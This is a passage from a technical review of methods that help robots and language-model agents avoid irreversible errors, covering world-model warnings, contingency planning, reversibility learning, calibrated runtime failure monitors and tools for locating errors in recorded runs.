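| ALFWorld, familiar layouts | 45.7% | 54.3% | 8.6 |
| ALFWorld, new layouts | 38.5% | 48.7% | 10.3 |
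| ScienceWorld, short tasks | 34.8% | 44.9% | 10.1 |
| ScienceWorld, medium tasks | 58.2% | 69.1% | 10.9 |
| ScienceWorld, long tasks | 44.3% | 57.4% | 13.1 |

The gain is large in the sliding puzzle, where the player can undo every move, and small in Sokoban. This suggests that avoiding irreversible moves is not the main benefit. The Sokoban rates are consistent with 64 test puzzles, in which case the gain there is two puzzles.

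The limit on decisions probably explains much of this. In Sokoban, the agent had six decisions, so if it looked at the board after every move, it could make only six moves. The best fixed block length was eight, the longest available, even though long blocks are the most dangerous. More attempts must have failed because the agent ran out of decisions than because of the extra deadlocks. PACE also used shorter blocks when it was far from the solution and longer ones when it was close, and Li and colleagues do not establish which of its choices caused the improvement.

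In both puzzles, errors built up within a block. A long block was less likely to follow an optimal path than it would have been if every move had been as reliable as the first. This supports the explanation of the Sokoban example, but it doesn't show how many puzzles are lost that way.

Simply asking a model to choose its own block length gave mixed results. GPT-5.6-Terra solved 57.8 percent of the Sokoban puzzles when it chose the length, compared with 43.8 percent with the best of four fixed lengths. On short ScienceWorld tasks, its success rate fell from 58.2 to 46.3 percent.

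### Warnings learned from failed runs

Looking more often takes time, so it would help to know which steps need the most care. SABER, a 2025 study of software agents, separated steps that change something, such as altering a booking, from steps that only read information. Wrong choices greatly reduced the odds of success when they changed something, but made little difference when the agent was only reading. Although this evidence comes from software rather than robots, it suggests concentrating checks on the steps that change something.

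A world model, which predicts the state that will follow an action, could provide such a check. Wang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Black-Box Large Language Model Agents with Pitfall Anticipation World Model*, first tested what such a model should predict. Before every action, a separate model trained from Qwen3.5-27B gave their agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a forecast. Without forecasts, the agent completed 54.6 percent of ScienceWorld tasks. It completed 58.5 percent with forecasts of the next observation, 65.6 percent with forecasts of the rest of the run, and 66.7 percent with forecasts up to the next subgoal.

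Most of these forecasts did not change the agent's choice. Among 400 that did, 77 percent warned of a problem, compared with 29 percent of 400 that left the choice unchanged. The researchers therefore built a world model that gives a forecast only when it predicts a problem.

They trained it on the agent's own failures. The agent attempted each training task three times, and another copy of Claude Sonnet 4.5 compared the failed attempts with successful ones. For each failure, this second copy looked for the first action that made the run unrecoverable, such as focusing on the wrong object or using up a substance the agent still needed. It then wrote a short prediction of what that action would lead to.

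The prediction could use only information available to the agent at the time. For example, a warning that included a later thermometer reading would train the world model to state facts that are unavailable when it is in use. The annotator also had to discard failures that no single action had caused, such as when an agent ran out of steps while still on track.

When every attempt at a task failed, the researchers gave the agent the correct guidance to produce a success for comparison. When every attempt succeeded, the annotator looked for wasted steps, so the warnings cover inefficient actions as well as irreversible ones.

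Harmless steps far outnumbered dangerous ones in these data. A world model trained on the original mixture issued warnings at only 3.2 percent of steps in ScienceWorld. With a balanced mixture, it did so at 26.4 percent of steps, and the agent's success rate was about five points higher. A second stage of training used reinforcement learning to reward warnings that helped the agent complete its task.

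In use, each step works as follows:

1. The agent proposes an action but does not carry it out.
2. The world model either stays silent, in which case the action goes ahead, or describes what is likely to go wrong.
3. The agent reads the warning and decides whether to keep its action or choose another.

For example, a task may require the agent to focus on the substance tin. If the agent proposes to focus on a tin cup, the world model can predict that this would end the attempt, because the cup is a container made of tin. Given this warning, the agent can keep looking. The agent still makes the decision, unlike with HELM's verifier. The world model also uses past runs in the same environment, which counterfactual foresight does not.

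With the fully trained world model, success rose from 54.6 to 78.9 percent on ScienceWorld and from 72.7 to 80.4 percent on WebArena-Lite, a set of website tasks. The world model also helped four other agents, including Claude Opus 4.5 and Kimi K2.5, without further training.

Part of the improvement came from information that a simpler method could also supply. Showing the agent a successful run of a similar task before it started raised its success rate on ScienceWorld to 70.2 percent. The world model reached 71.4 percent after its first stage of training, so its advantage became clear only after the second. When the researchers gave several other methods the same second stage on ScienceWorld, the world model still did best.

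Wang, Ding and colleagues report completed tasks, which do not show how many irreversible errors the warnings prevented, because a warning can also turn a failure into a success by saving ten wasted steps. The instructions to the world model state that "focus on" is irreversible and include the tin cup as an example, so these tests are weak evidence of whether it would recognise an irreversible action it had not been told about. The world model also needs failed runs to learn from, which are easy to produce in a text simulator but harder to obtain if each one uses up a real sample.

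### Predictions that average a fall and a safe crossing

Many robot planners predict a single future as a list of numbers, which can leave out a serious risk that a warning in words could include as a second possible outcome. *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (Chowdhury, Sakib and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in planners that use no language model.

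Their example is an agent that can cross a patch of ice or walk around it. It falls through in half of its crossings and then stays stuck. Suppose that a predictor has to describe the result with one number x, where 1 means that the agent has crossed and 0 means that it has fallen. If p is the chance of a fall, the average squared error of the prediction is

p × x² + (1 − p) × (1 − x)²

This is smallest when x = 1 − p. With a 50 percent chance of a fall, the predictor learns to output 0.5, a position between the two outcomes where the agent never ends up. More training does not help, because 0.5 already minimizes this measure. The planner treats this as partial progress and chooses the ice.

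Chowdhury and colleagues build CoLaP by adding three parts to an existing planner, LeWorldModel. The first part samples eight possible futures for each plan instead of predicting one average future, so some of the predictions now include the fall.

The second changes how the planner judges those futures. LeWorldModel measures how close the predicted state looks to the goal, so an agent stuck in the ice near the goal can score better than one walking safely around it. CoLaP estimates how long the agent will take to arrive. The direct route takes 10 time steps if all goes well, and a fall costs the full 50 steps of the attempt. The average is therefore

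0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 50 = 30 steps

The detour takes 20 steps, so CoLaP chooses it.

Under this rule, the planner still accepts a risk of an irreversible outcome if the risk is low enough. With the same routes and a time limit of L steps, it would cross the ice whenever the risk was below 10 / (L − 10). That threshold is 25 percent for a limit of 50 steps and about 2 percent for 500. The planner counts only lost time, so an owner who also cares about the robot, or about the only plate in the house, would have to add a penalty for damage to them.

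The time estimate also has to differ by direction, because falling takes one step but climbing out is impossible. If the estimate were the same in both directions, a fallen agent would appear to be one step from where it had stood, and so at most one step further from the goal. CoLaP learns its estimate from recorded runs, keeping consecutive images at most one step apart and pushing other pairs further apart. Since no recorded agent climbs out after a fall, the training doesn't limit the estimated time for getting out.

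The third part lets the later steps of a plan depend on what the agent sees. In another example, one of two doors is locked, and a switch shows which. Guessing takes 14 steps on average, while checking the switch first takes 12. If a planner must fix every step in advance, the trip to the switch is wasted because the plan can't change based on what the switch shows.

Chowdhury and colleagues tested CoLaP on nine simulated tasks. Seven include a random, irreversible outcome, and a typical attempt to cross the hazard fails half the time. The other two involve a locked door and harmless random pushes.

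| Task | What can go wrong | LeWorldModel | CoLaP |
|---|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom-Trap | The agent falls through ice | 75.0% | 99.5% |
| TwoRoom-Bridge | The floor gives way at one of two doors | 39.0% | 83.5% |
| Reacher-Thin | An arm breaks on a thin patch | 60.5% | 92.0% |
| Reacher-Hazard | An arm breaks on a patch at the edge of its reach | 57.0% | 90.5% |
| PushT-Pit | A pushed block falls into a pit | 37.5% | 13.5% |
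| PushT-Pusher | The pusher falls into a pit | 46.0% | 50.5% |
| Cube-Drop | A cube slips into a hole | 0.0% | 0.5% |
| TwoRoom-LockedDoor | One of two doors is locked | 0.0% | 71.0% |
| TwoRoom-Slip | Random pushes, nothing irreversible | 93.5% | 100.0% |
| Average | | 45.4% | 66.8% |

The average over the seven irreversible tasks rose less, from 45.0 to 61.4 percent. CoLaP did very well at moving an agent or an arm past a hazard, but poorly at handling objects, which is closer to most household and laboratory work. On each of the three object tasks, at least one policy that had learned to act without planning ahead did better than CoLaP. The best of these policies succeeded in 42.0, 65.5 and 32.5 percent of attempts.

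Handling risk better could not make up for weaknesses elsewhere in the planner. In Cube-Drop, the planner's internal description of the scene hardly changes when the cube moves, so the planner drops the cube and matches only the arm's position to the goal image. In PushT-Pit, the safe route begins by moving away from the goal, and its benefit comes later than the planner looks ahead. LeWorldModel pushes the block straight across and sometimes succeeds.

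On the first four tasks in the table, Chowdhury and colleagues also tested the three parts separately. Success averaged 55.4 percent with none of them. Sampling several futures raised it to 61.9 percent, and the new time estimate alone raised it to 67.9 percent. Together, these two raised it to 88.9 percent. The planner's predictions have to include the fall, and it also has to rate a fall as worse than a delay. Plans that depend on later observations added only 2.5 points, because a fall on these tasks comes without warning.

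Eight sampled futures are enough when half of all crossings fail, because the chance that none of them contains a fall is 0.4 percent. But if a gripper drops a plate once in 50 attempts, eight samples will contain a drop only about 15 percent of the time. A planner would need many more samples, or a separate estimate of the risk, to account for accidents this rare.

Chowdhury and colleagues also prepared the training data using information that a real robot would lack. Moments just before a random outcome are rare, so they found them from positions that the simulator had recorded, then selected the data so that up to half of the training sequences for the part that generates the futures contained them.

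### Learning from the order of events

An agent could instead learn which changes are irreversible by noticing which states always come before others. Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021), in *There Is No Turning Back*, trained a neural network to put pairs of events from recorded runs in chronological order. The recordings show the correct order, so nobody has to label any action as reversible or irreversible.

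If a video contains a whole plate and a broken one, the whole plate came first. A picture of a fork on the left of a table and another of it on the right give no such clue, because the robot may have moved it either way. The measure behind this idea, called precedence, can be written for two states A and B as

precedence(A, B) = pairs in which A comes before B / all pairs of A and B

A value near 1 means that A almost always comes first, and a value near 0.5 means that the order varies. The method in Google Research's *Self-Supervised Reversibility-Aware Reinforcement Learning* treats the move from A to B as irreversible if the network predicts with high confidence that A comes before B.

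A later paper, *Learning to Undo* (Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal, 2025), appears to reverse this. Its formula counts how often the second state comes before the first, but the paper still treats a value near 1 as a sign that the move from the first to the second is irreversible. With this formula, a high value should instead indicate that the opposite move is irreversible. If an engineer copied both the formula and the explanation, the robot would avoid repairs and allow actions that break things.

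Even in the right direction, the order of events can mislead, because it reflects what the agent did and not what it could have done. If a robot only ever puts mugs away, its recordings always show a mug on the table before the same mug in the cabinet, so storing a mug looks as irreversible as breaking it. Sorstkins and colleagues note that the method can label reversible changes as irreversible when an agent behaves almost the same way every time or rarely returns to earlier states. This is a serious problem for task-driven robots, since most of their useful work changes things in one direction.

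The method also compares only events that are close together in a run. If a robot takes an hour to fetch a replacement part, the comparison may leave out the repair, and the network would not learn that the repair was possible.

Sorstkins and colleagues propose directly counting how often an agent returns to a state within a set number of steps. They tested this in small grid worlds, where exact returns are possible. The count is simpler, and a longer limit can capture slower repairs, but an agent that never tries to go back still scores zero. CoLaP's time estimate has the same weakness, because it learns that the ice is inescapable from recordings in which nobody escapes. It would learn the same about a cabinet if the recordings never showed a robot taking a mug out. To find out which changes are irreversible, the robot has to try to undo them, preferably in a simulator or with expendable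 objects.

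## Monitors that watch a robot while it acts

A robot that can identify irreversible changes may still fail to detect that it is about to cause one. A runtime monitor is a program that scores a run as it happens and raises an alarm when failure looks likely. To prevent an irreversible error, the monitor has to raise the alarm before the robot takes the damaging step. Most published tests measure only whether the monitor raised an alarm at any point in a failed run, which is easier to achieve.

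### From a reading to an alarm

Most recent monitors watch vision-language-action models. At every step, or whenever the model plans its next few movements, the monitor takes a reading, turns it into a failure score (usually between 0 and 1), and compares the score with a threshold.

Monitors differ mainly in the data they use. Some use the model's internal activations, the numbers its neural network computes on the way to an action. These require almost no extra computation, because the model produces them anyway. Others have the model propose actions many times from the same images and measure how much the proposals disagree, which is slow. In *REAP*, Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026) measured 224 milliseconds per check for one such method, compared with 67 milliseconds for the robot's own model.

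A third group of monitors uses a world model to predict what the cameras will show after the proposed movements. They usually predict a compressed description of the image instead of the image itself. HELM's verifier also scored actions before the robot took them, but without predicting a new image.

A small neural network usually produces the score. It learns from recorded runs, and in most cases the only label is whether each run succeeded.

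### Setting the threshold from 19 successful runs

If the threshold is too low, the monitor raises false alarms in successful runs, and if it is too high, the monitor misses failures. Conformal calibration sets the threshold using successful runs that the monitor did not train on, so that false alarms stay at or below a chosen rate.

Suppose an engineer has recordings of 19 successful table-laying runs and accepts a false alarm in 5 percent of successful runs. She applies the monitor to each recording, notes the highest score in each run, and sets the threshold at the largest of these 19 scores. The next successful run causes a false alarm only if its highest score is above that threshold. If all 20 runs took place under the same conditions, each is equally likely to have the highest score, so the chance of a false alarm is 1 in 20, or 5 percent.

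With n successful runs and an accepted rate α, the threshold is the k-th lowest peak, where

k = (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up

A rate of 5 percent needs at least 19 runs, because with 18 runs k is still 19 and there are only 18 peaks. A rate of 2 percent needs at least 49 runs. With 99 runs and a rate of 5 percent, the threshold is the fifth-highest peak, so one unusual run no longer determines it.

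The 5 percent false-alarm rate is an average over all the sets of 19 runs the engineer might have recorded. If her runs happen to be unusually smooth, the threshold will be too low. There is about a 14 percent chance that the true false-alarm rate is above 10 percent. The guarantee also applies only to runs like the recorded ones, so new lighting or different plates can invalidate it.

The calculation uses no failed runs, so it cannot guarantee that the monitor catches failures. A monitor that assigned scores at random would satisfy the guarantee the calculation does provide, but would catch only about 5 percent of failures.

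The guarantee also doesn't cover timing. Suppose the gripper starts to lose the plate at step 40, when the score is 0.55. The plate breaks at step 46, and the score reaches 0.80 at step 48. With a threshold of 0.62, the alarm comes two steps after the plate breaks, but most tests would still count this failure as detected. If the engineer accepts false alarms in 10 percent of successful runs, the threshold drops to the second-highest peak score. If that score is 0.53, the alarm comes at step 40, six steps before the plate breaks.

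### Thresholds that vary during a run

Scores also rise in successful runs, for example while the robot is grasping something. A single threshold has to allow for the riskiest moment, which makes it too lenient at other times. Park, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, use a method that adjusts the threshold over time:

1. From 30 percent of the successful calibration runs, they calculate the average score at each step and how far scores spread around it.
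2. In each of the remaining runs, they find the moment when the score is furthest above the average, measured in multiples of the spread at that step.
3. They rank these largest excesses and pick one, h, by the same kind of rule as before. With 19 runs in this group and a 5 percent rate, h is the largest excess.

The threshold at step t is then

average score at t + h × spread at t

Suppose h is 2. At the start of a run, the average is 0.10 and the spread is 0.05, so the threshold is 0.20. During a grasp, the average is 0.30 and the spread is 0.15, so the threshold is 0.60. A score of 0.40 would therefore raise an alarm at the start but not during the grasp.

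Because the second step takes one value from each whole run, the guarantee still covers the whole run. If an engineer instead allowed a 5 percent false-alarm rate at each of 50 independent steps, 92 percent of successful runs would have at least one false alarm.

Scores at neighbouring steps are similar, so the real effect is smaller, but Liu and colleagues still found a substantial effect in simulation. With step-by-step thresholds, the average first alarm in failed runs moved from 45 to 15 percent of the way through, and balanced accuracy fell from 74 to 62 percent. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures that the monitor detects and the share of successful runs in which it raises no alarm, so a monitor that always or never raises an alarm scores 50 percent.

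Both versions measured time as a share of the run's total length, which is unknown until the run ends. When the thresholds were based on the number of steps since the start instead, balanced accuracy was 64.5 percent and the first alarm came, on average, 68.5 percent of the way through the run. Dividing by total length may itself help separate failed runs from successful ones after the fact, because failed runs tend to continue to the time limit while successful ones end early.

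### Learning when a failure starts

Much of this work starts from SAFE, which Gu and colleagues introduced in 2025. *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) explains that in SAFE, a small network reads the activations just before the model's final layer and estimates the risk that the run will fail. The risk threshold varies over time and is calibrated on successful runs. One version of SAFE scores each step on its own, and another uses a type of network called an LSTM to take earlier steps into account as well.

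Other researchers' tests of SAFE give very different results. On LIBERO-Long, the ten simulated tasks also used to test HELM, the single-step version's balanced accuracy ranges from 50 to 87 percent. The tests used different robot models, training labels and calibration data, so results can only be meaningfully compared within one paper.

The training labels are a particular weakness. If a robot picks up a mug correctly but drops it at the end, labelling the whole run a failure trains the monitor to treat the good grasp as a failure too. Liu and colleagues trained the single-step version of SAFE for OpenVLA with two kinds of label. When every step of a failed run had the label 1, balanced accuracy was 80 percent, but the average first alarm came 92.5 percent of the way through the run, or about 89 percent counting only the failures that the monitor caught. When the label rose steadily from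 0 to 1 during a failed run, balanced accuracy fell to 69 percent, but the average alarm came at 64 percent, so this less accurate monitor would have been more useful for preventing damage.

A steadily rising label is only a guess about when the trouble began. Hide-and-Seek, Park and colleagues' monitor, is trained to find that moment using only whether each run succeeded or failed. Training pushes the highest score in a failed run above the highest score in a successful one. It also finds the sharpest rise in a failed run's score and pushes the scores after it above the scores before it.

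On LIBERO tasks that were not in the training data, Hide-and-Seek had a balanced accuracy of 83 percent with OpenVLA and 89 percent with π0, compared with 78 and 80 percent for SAFE. With π0.5 on VLABench, another simulated benchmark, Hide-and-Seek had 71 percent and SAFE had 64 percent. The thresholds for these tasks came from other tasks, so the false-alarm guarantee holds only approximately.

Park and colleagues had GPT-5.2 mark when each failure began in the LIBERO videos, and report that alarms came near that point. In one example, the score rises fastest as a book starts to slip from the gripper and peaks when the book drops. The robot might have time to tighten its grip if the alarm came when the slip started, but not if it came at the drop.

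Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026), in *FailureSpot*, went through simulated LIBERO runs frame by frame and marked the first clear deviation from the task, such as missing an object or getting stuck. If the robot recovered and succeeded, they also marked when it recovered. They had 500 runs each from π0, π0-FAST and OpenVLA.

Their monitor needs few of these labels. It first learns from rough signals in the robot's commands, such as successive plans that contradict each other or unusually large movements. People then label the runs it is least certain about, up to 15 percent of the runs on three tasks. Most of the monitor's accuracy comes from these human labels. With π0, the rough signals alone ranked steps worse than chance. One reason may be that the published formula adds the size of the movements to the failure score, so a frozen robot can receive a low failure score.

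Ma and colleagues used ROC-AUC to measure how well the score separates failing steps from normal ones. ROC-AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen failing step scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one, so 50 percent is no better than guessing. On seven tasks that were not in the training data, the best version of FailureSpot reached 90.5 percent with π0, compared with 76.6 percent for the best version of SAFE. With π0-FAST, they reached 85.8 and 81.9 percent, respectively. With OpenVLA, SAFE was slightly better, at 67.7 percent compared with 66.5 percent.

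FailureSpot's average alarm came before the average first deviation at the setting with the highest balanced accuracy. The result appears in a graph without exact lead times, and the average can be early even when many alarms are late. If half the alarms came 30 steps early and the other half 10 steps late, the average would be 10 steps early.

A first deviation also differs from an irreversible step. After a missed grasp, the robot can usually try again, so even a late alarm may be useful. When a plate slips, it may break less than a second later. With a latent failure, the irreversible step may come long before anyone watching the video would mark a deviation.

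### Tasks with thousands of steps

LIBERO runs last a few hundred steps. In longer tasks, a single image is harder to interpret. A cube on the table is normal before a grasp, a sign of failure after the robot has tried to lift it, and correct once the robot has put it down. In *Foresight*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) therefore built a monitor that uses the history of the run. A world model predicts a compressed description of the scene after each planned group of movements, and a second network reads all the predictions so far in sequence.

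The table gives balanced accuracy in simulation. The lengths are averages for successful runs.

| Tasks | Robot's model | Average length | SAFE (LSTM version) | Foresight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Long, 10 tasks | π0-FAST | 253 steps | 88% | 94% |
| ManiSkill-Long, 4 tasks | π0-FAST | 1,484 steps | 74% | 80% |
| BEHAVIOR, 4 tasks | Revised π0.5 | 8,557 steps | 64% | 78% |

The BEHAVIOR runs come from the system that won the 2025 challenge. History mattered most on these runs, since a version of Foresight that scored each prediction separately reached only 56 percent.

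Zhang and colleagues chose the false-alarm limit that gave each method its best balanced accuracy. For Foresight on BEHAVIOR, this was 20 percent. If the actual false-alarm rate equaled that limit, the monitor caught about 76 percent of failures. On the other two sets of tasks, the chosen limit was 2 percent, which takes at least 49 successful calibration runs to guarantee. The published success rates and data splits imply only about 25 such runs for LIBERO-Long and ten for ManiSkill-Long, which can guarantee limits no lower than about 4 and 9 percent, respectively.

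The paper reports accuracy for whole runs and gives no average detection times. In one BEHAVIOR example, the robot failed to grasp the first of two hot dogs, and the alarm came before the run ended. Successful runs of this task average 9,654 steps, so the alarm could still have come thousands of steps after the missed grasp. These results do not show whether the monitor would raise an alarm before an irreversible step.

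### Scoring an action before the robot takes it

Liu and colleagues' monitor, ReAP, computes a risk score from the current camera images. It also predicts what the scene will look like after the robot's next planned movements and scores that prediction in the same way. It raises an alarm if either score crosses its own threshold.

The second score can in principle be used to stop a harmful movement before it starts, but it covers only one step for OpenVLA and ten for the other models. Extending the prediction to 30 steps did not improve the results. The planned movements do contribute to the score's accuracy. When Liu and colleagues replaced them with movements from another run of the same task, balanced accuracy fell from 76 to 67 percent.

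The table compares ReAP with the single-step version of SAFE, which Liu and colleagues trained with the rising labels. The shares of failures caught and of false alarms are derived from the paper's published scores. RoboTwin is a set of simulated two-arm tasks, from which the researchers chose eight for each model. Fast-WAM is a robot model based on video prediction. The last column shows how far into a failed run the first alarm came, on average, with a missed failure counted as 100 percent.

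| Robot's model and tasks | Monitor | Failures caught | False alarms | First alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-Long | SAFE | 49% | 12% | 64% |
| | ReAP | 81% | 27% | 33% |
| π0, LIBERO-Long | SAFE | 84% | 11% | 38% |
| | ReAP | 78% | 5% | 40% |
| π0.5, RoboTwin | SAFE | 55% | 22% | 61% |
| | ReAP | 86% | 29% | 31% |
| Fast-WAM, RoboTwin | SAFE | 30% | 18% | 72% |
| | ReAP | 66% | 11% | 59% |

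The thresholds allowed false alarms in 15 percent of successful runs on average, but ReAP exceeded this with OpenVLA and π0.5. This is partly because each of its two scores has its own 15 percent allowance, so together they can raise false alarms in up to 30 percent of successful runs. Giving each score an allowance of 7.5 percent would keep the total to at most 15 percent, but ReAP would then raise alarms later or miss more failures.

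ReAP has the clearest timing results of these monitors. Liu and colleagues had a vision-language model, Qwen3.5-9B, estimate when each LIBERO failure began. For the failures ReAP caught, its alarm came on average 8 percent of the run's length before that point with OpenVLA and 4.5 percent before it with π0. SAFE's alarms came on average 5 and 2 percent after it. Failed runs lasted 535 steps, so 8 percent is about 43 steps. That could be enough time to stop a bad movement, if the estimated start is accurate and the damage does not come earlier.

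The advantage shrinks on new tasks. When Liu and colleagues trained ReAP on seven LIBERO tasks and tested it on the other three, its balanced accuracy with OpenVLA fell from 77 to 68 percent, even though they had set its thresholds using successful runs of the new tasks.

### Changed conditions and real robots

Conformal calibration assumes that future runs will resemble the recorded ones, yet monitors are most useful when something has changed. To create SAFECAST, Rajaprakash and colleagues add runs with distracting objects or reworded instructions to SAFE's training and calibration data. SAFECAST covers only the kinds of change included in this data, and the researchers note that it does not restore the formal guarantee under other changes.

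The table reports F1, which combines the share of failures a monitor catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. F1 gives no direct credit for staying silent in a successful run, so a monitor that always raises an alarm can score well if failures are common. The table includes such a monitor for comparison and averages the scores over many threshold settings.

| Test | Always raising an alarm | SAFE | SAFECAST |
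|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, π0 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Simulated, OpenVLA | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Real robot, π0 | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| Real robot, π0-FAST | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.81 |

SAFECAST improves on SAFE in every test, but on the real robot with π0 it does worse than an alarm that is always on. Such an alarm has an F1 score of 0.73, which SAFECAST did not reach at any setting tested, even when the threshold allowed false alarms in 90 percent of successful runs. The paper also reports a ROC-AUC, but calculates it only over the settings tested, so it is not comparable with the figures in other papers. F1 and ROC-AUC are both calculated over whole runs, so neither shows whether an alarm came before the damage.

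Three of the other monitors also have results from real robots:

| Monitor | Robot and model | Tasks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide-and-Seek | xArm 6 with π0.5 | Two groups of tasks, named Cube and Kitchen | Balanced accuracy of 97% on familiar tasks, and 91% and 97% on new ones |
| Foresight | ReactorX with ACT, π0.5 or SmolVLA, and Franka with GR00T N1.5 | Picking up and arranging objects | ROC-AUC of 93%, 87%, 79% and 89% |
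| ReAP | Two PIPER arms with π0.5 | Folding cloth, stacking plates, picking up cubes | Balanced accuracy of 71%, 90% and 80% |

FailureSpot has been tested only in simulation.

Park and colleagues also report that Hide-and-Seek had a time-weighted accuracy of 80 to 88 percent on the real robot. This measure gives less credit for late alarms. Zhang and colleagues again report only whole-run results for Foresight.

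Liu and colleagues do not list detection times for their real-robot tests, but their accuracy scores with and without a penalty for late alarms give a range for the average. Among the failures that ReAP caught, the average alarm came somewhere between 16 and 21 percent of the way through for stacking plates, 16 and 27 percent for picking up cubes, and 22 and 52 percent for folding cloth. Nobody marked when these failures began or became irreversible, so even an early alarm may have come too late.

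Zhang and colleagues also trained Foresight on runs by one model and tested it on another. A monitor trained on π0.5 reached a ROC-AUC of 94 percent on ACT, a simpler model, but one trained on ACT reached only 56 percent on π0.5. They suggest that π0.5 recovers from mistakes that ACT does not. If π0.5 misses a toy lion, for example, it may pick up a banana and then return for the lion. A monitor trained only on ACT may treat the miss as the start of a failure, because it has learned which mistakes usually end in failure for ACT rather than which mistakes are irreversible.

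Liu and colleagues recorded ReAP's alarms on the real robot but let every run continue. They could therefore compare all the monitors on the same runs, but could not tell whether stopping the robot at the alarm would have saved the task.

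## Locating the error from the record of a run

After a failed run, an investigator has the complete record and can use later events to explain earlier ones, whereas a runtime monitor has to detect errors while the robot is still moving. The investigator may want to find the subgoal the agent never reached, its first mistake, or the step at which it lost its chance of success. These can be three different points in the run, and most methods are designed to find only one.

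### Progress trackers

StageTracker, part of *RoboCasa-Shift*, divides a task into an ordered list of subgoals, each with an automated test of the simulator's state. For soaking a pan, the tests check whether the pan is in the sink, the sponge is in the sink, and the water is on. At every step, StageTracker runs only the test for the current subgoal. When the test passes, StageTracker stores the step number, permanently marks the subgoal complete, and moves on to the next. If the run fails, it reports the first subgoal that it never marked complete.

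A record of the subgoals reached shows how far each run got. In tests of the robot model GR00T N1.5, turning the external camera by up to 6 degrees and slightly blurring the images each lowered the success rate by 18.8 points. Among runs that succeeded under normal conditions but failed with one of these changes, 4 of 21 never reached the first subgoal with the turned camera, compared with 8 of 22 with the blur. *RoboCasa-Shift* treats this as a difference in where the failures occur, but with so few runs it could easily be due to chance. The result for the strongest blur is clearer, since all 59 such failures came before the first subgoal.

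*Grana* describes a model that estimates progress from camera images, so it also works on recordings of real robots. The model chooses the unfinished subtask from a list and estimates how much of it is complete. If k subtasks come before the chosen one, p is the completed fraction of that subtask, and K is the total number, then

progress = (k + p) / K

In one training example, a robot assembling a toy aeroplane has finished six of nine subtasks and is inserting a screw. Its progress through the task is 0.76 when it loses the screw. Progress then falls to 6/9, or 0.67, and stays there while the robot carries a drill to the empty hole. Progress rises again only after the robot picks the screw back up. An investigator can therefore use the drop to find when the robot lost the screw. After training on 15 labelled runs of this task, the model's progress estimates were typically off by about 0.3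 of a subtask.

Neither tracker separately re-tests the subgoals that came before the current one. Suppose a robot lays a fork, a knife, a glass and a napkin, in that order, and its forearm pushes the fork out of position while it lowers the plate:

| Moment | Conditions that hold | StageTracker | Grana's formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| The napkin is in place | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0.8 |
| The plate is halfway down and the fork has moved | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0.9 |
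| The plate is in place | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 1.0 |

A run can fail even though StageTracker has marked every subgoal as complete, which leaves no incomplete subgoal to help locate the error. In *RoboCasa-Shift*, this happened in some failed runs of the pan-soaking task, which had three subgoals. The robot may have undone one of them, or the benchmark's official test for success may be stricter than the tracker's three tests. *RoboCasa-Shift* had checked StageTracker on 20 successful demonstrations, which could not show how it handles this kind of failure.

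Grana's model chooses the subtask again at every reading, so it could in principle switch back to the fork. But k would then be 0 and the score would drop to between 0 and 0.2, as if the knife, glass and napkin were gone too. The formula can't represent an early subtask being undone while later ones remain complete.

A tracker that tested all five conditions at every step and stored each change would avoid both problems. Its log would show that the fork's condition became false while the plate was on its way down, which gives the time of the error and its likely cause. These tests are easy to run in a simulator, but on a real robot each one needs a clear view of the object.

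Progress estimates are still useful for detecting errors in the current subtask. In a test on toy tractor assembly, Grana's model checked for stalled progress and for jumps to a later subtask, such as reaching for the drill before a wheel was on. Either sign made the robot compare several predicted futures before it acted. The robot completed 9 of 10 assemblies with this method and 2 of 10 without it.

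### Recognising a failure in household images

Many records contain only images and a list of actions. In *FAER*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether vision-language models can recognise failures in such records. They inserted three kinds of failure into household tasks in the VirtualHome simulator: the agent drops an object, fails to grab it, or looks for it in the wrong room. The data set has 3,323 runs across 65 tasks. A model sees the goal, the earlier actions, and four images from the latest part of a run. It must then decide whether something went wrong, name the type of failure, describe it, and choose the next action.

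| Model | Detect | Classify | Describe | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70.6% | 74.7% | 60.5% | 77.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.9% | 81.4% | 44.0% | 69.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 62.3% | 66.7% | 36.2% | 62.8% |
| Average of all models tested | 56.1% | 59.3% | 27.9% | 53.5% |

About half of the test cases contain no failure, so a model that always answered "no" to the first question would score about 50 percent. Several models came close to this. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, for example, detected only 0.2 percent of the failures. GPT-4o missed 28 percent of the failures and raised a false alarm in about 31 percent of the normal cases. The test included no current-generation models.

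Poor vision explains only part of the problem. When Song and colleagues replaced the images with a text description of the simulator's true state, the best language model still detected failures with 74 percent accuracy. One reason may be that an agent that has failed by walking into the wrong room looks much like one that is searching normally.

Choosing a correction was easy once a model knew what had happened. For example, if the agent has dropped the cereal, the correct action is to pick it up. Given the right answers to the first three questions, GPT-4o chose the correct next action more than 99 percent of the time, even without images. The correction scores in the table therefore mostly measure whether a model understood the failure. They don't cover irreversible errors, because every failure in the data set comes with an action that repairs it.

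### Finding the first mistake

FAER concerns the latest part of a run, but an investigator may have to search hundreds of steps. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, studied 2,518 runs by agents that repaired software, worked in a computer terminal or analysed scientific data. None of the tasks was physical. Human annotators marked the first mistake in each run, defined as the earliest decision that was wrong given what the agent knew at the time and led away from a solution. Such a mistake did not necessarily prevent the agent from recovering.

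After a first mistake, agents still solved the task in 30.5 percent of runs. In 38.5 percent, they never noticed the mistake, according to language models that read their later reasoning. Agents repairing software recovered in 72 percent of runs, often because a failing test exposed the error, while agents working in a terminal recovered in 19 percent. A kitchen robot has no such test to reveal that a fork has moved, so the terminal result may be the better guide to physical work.

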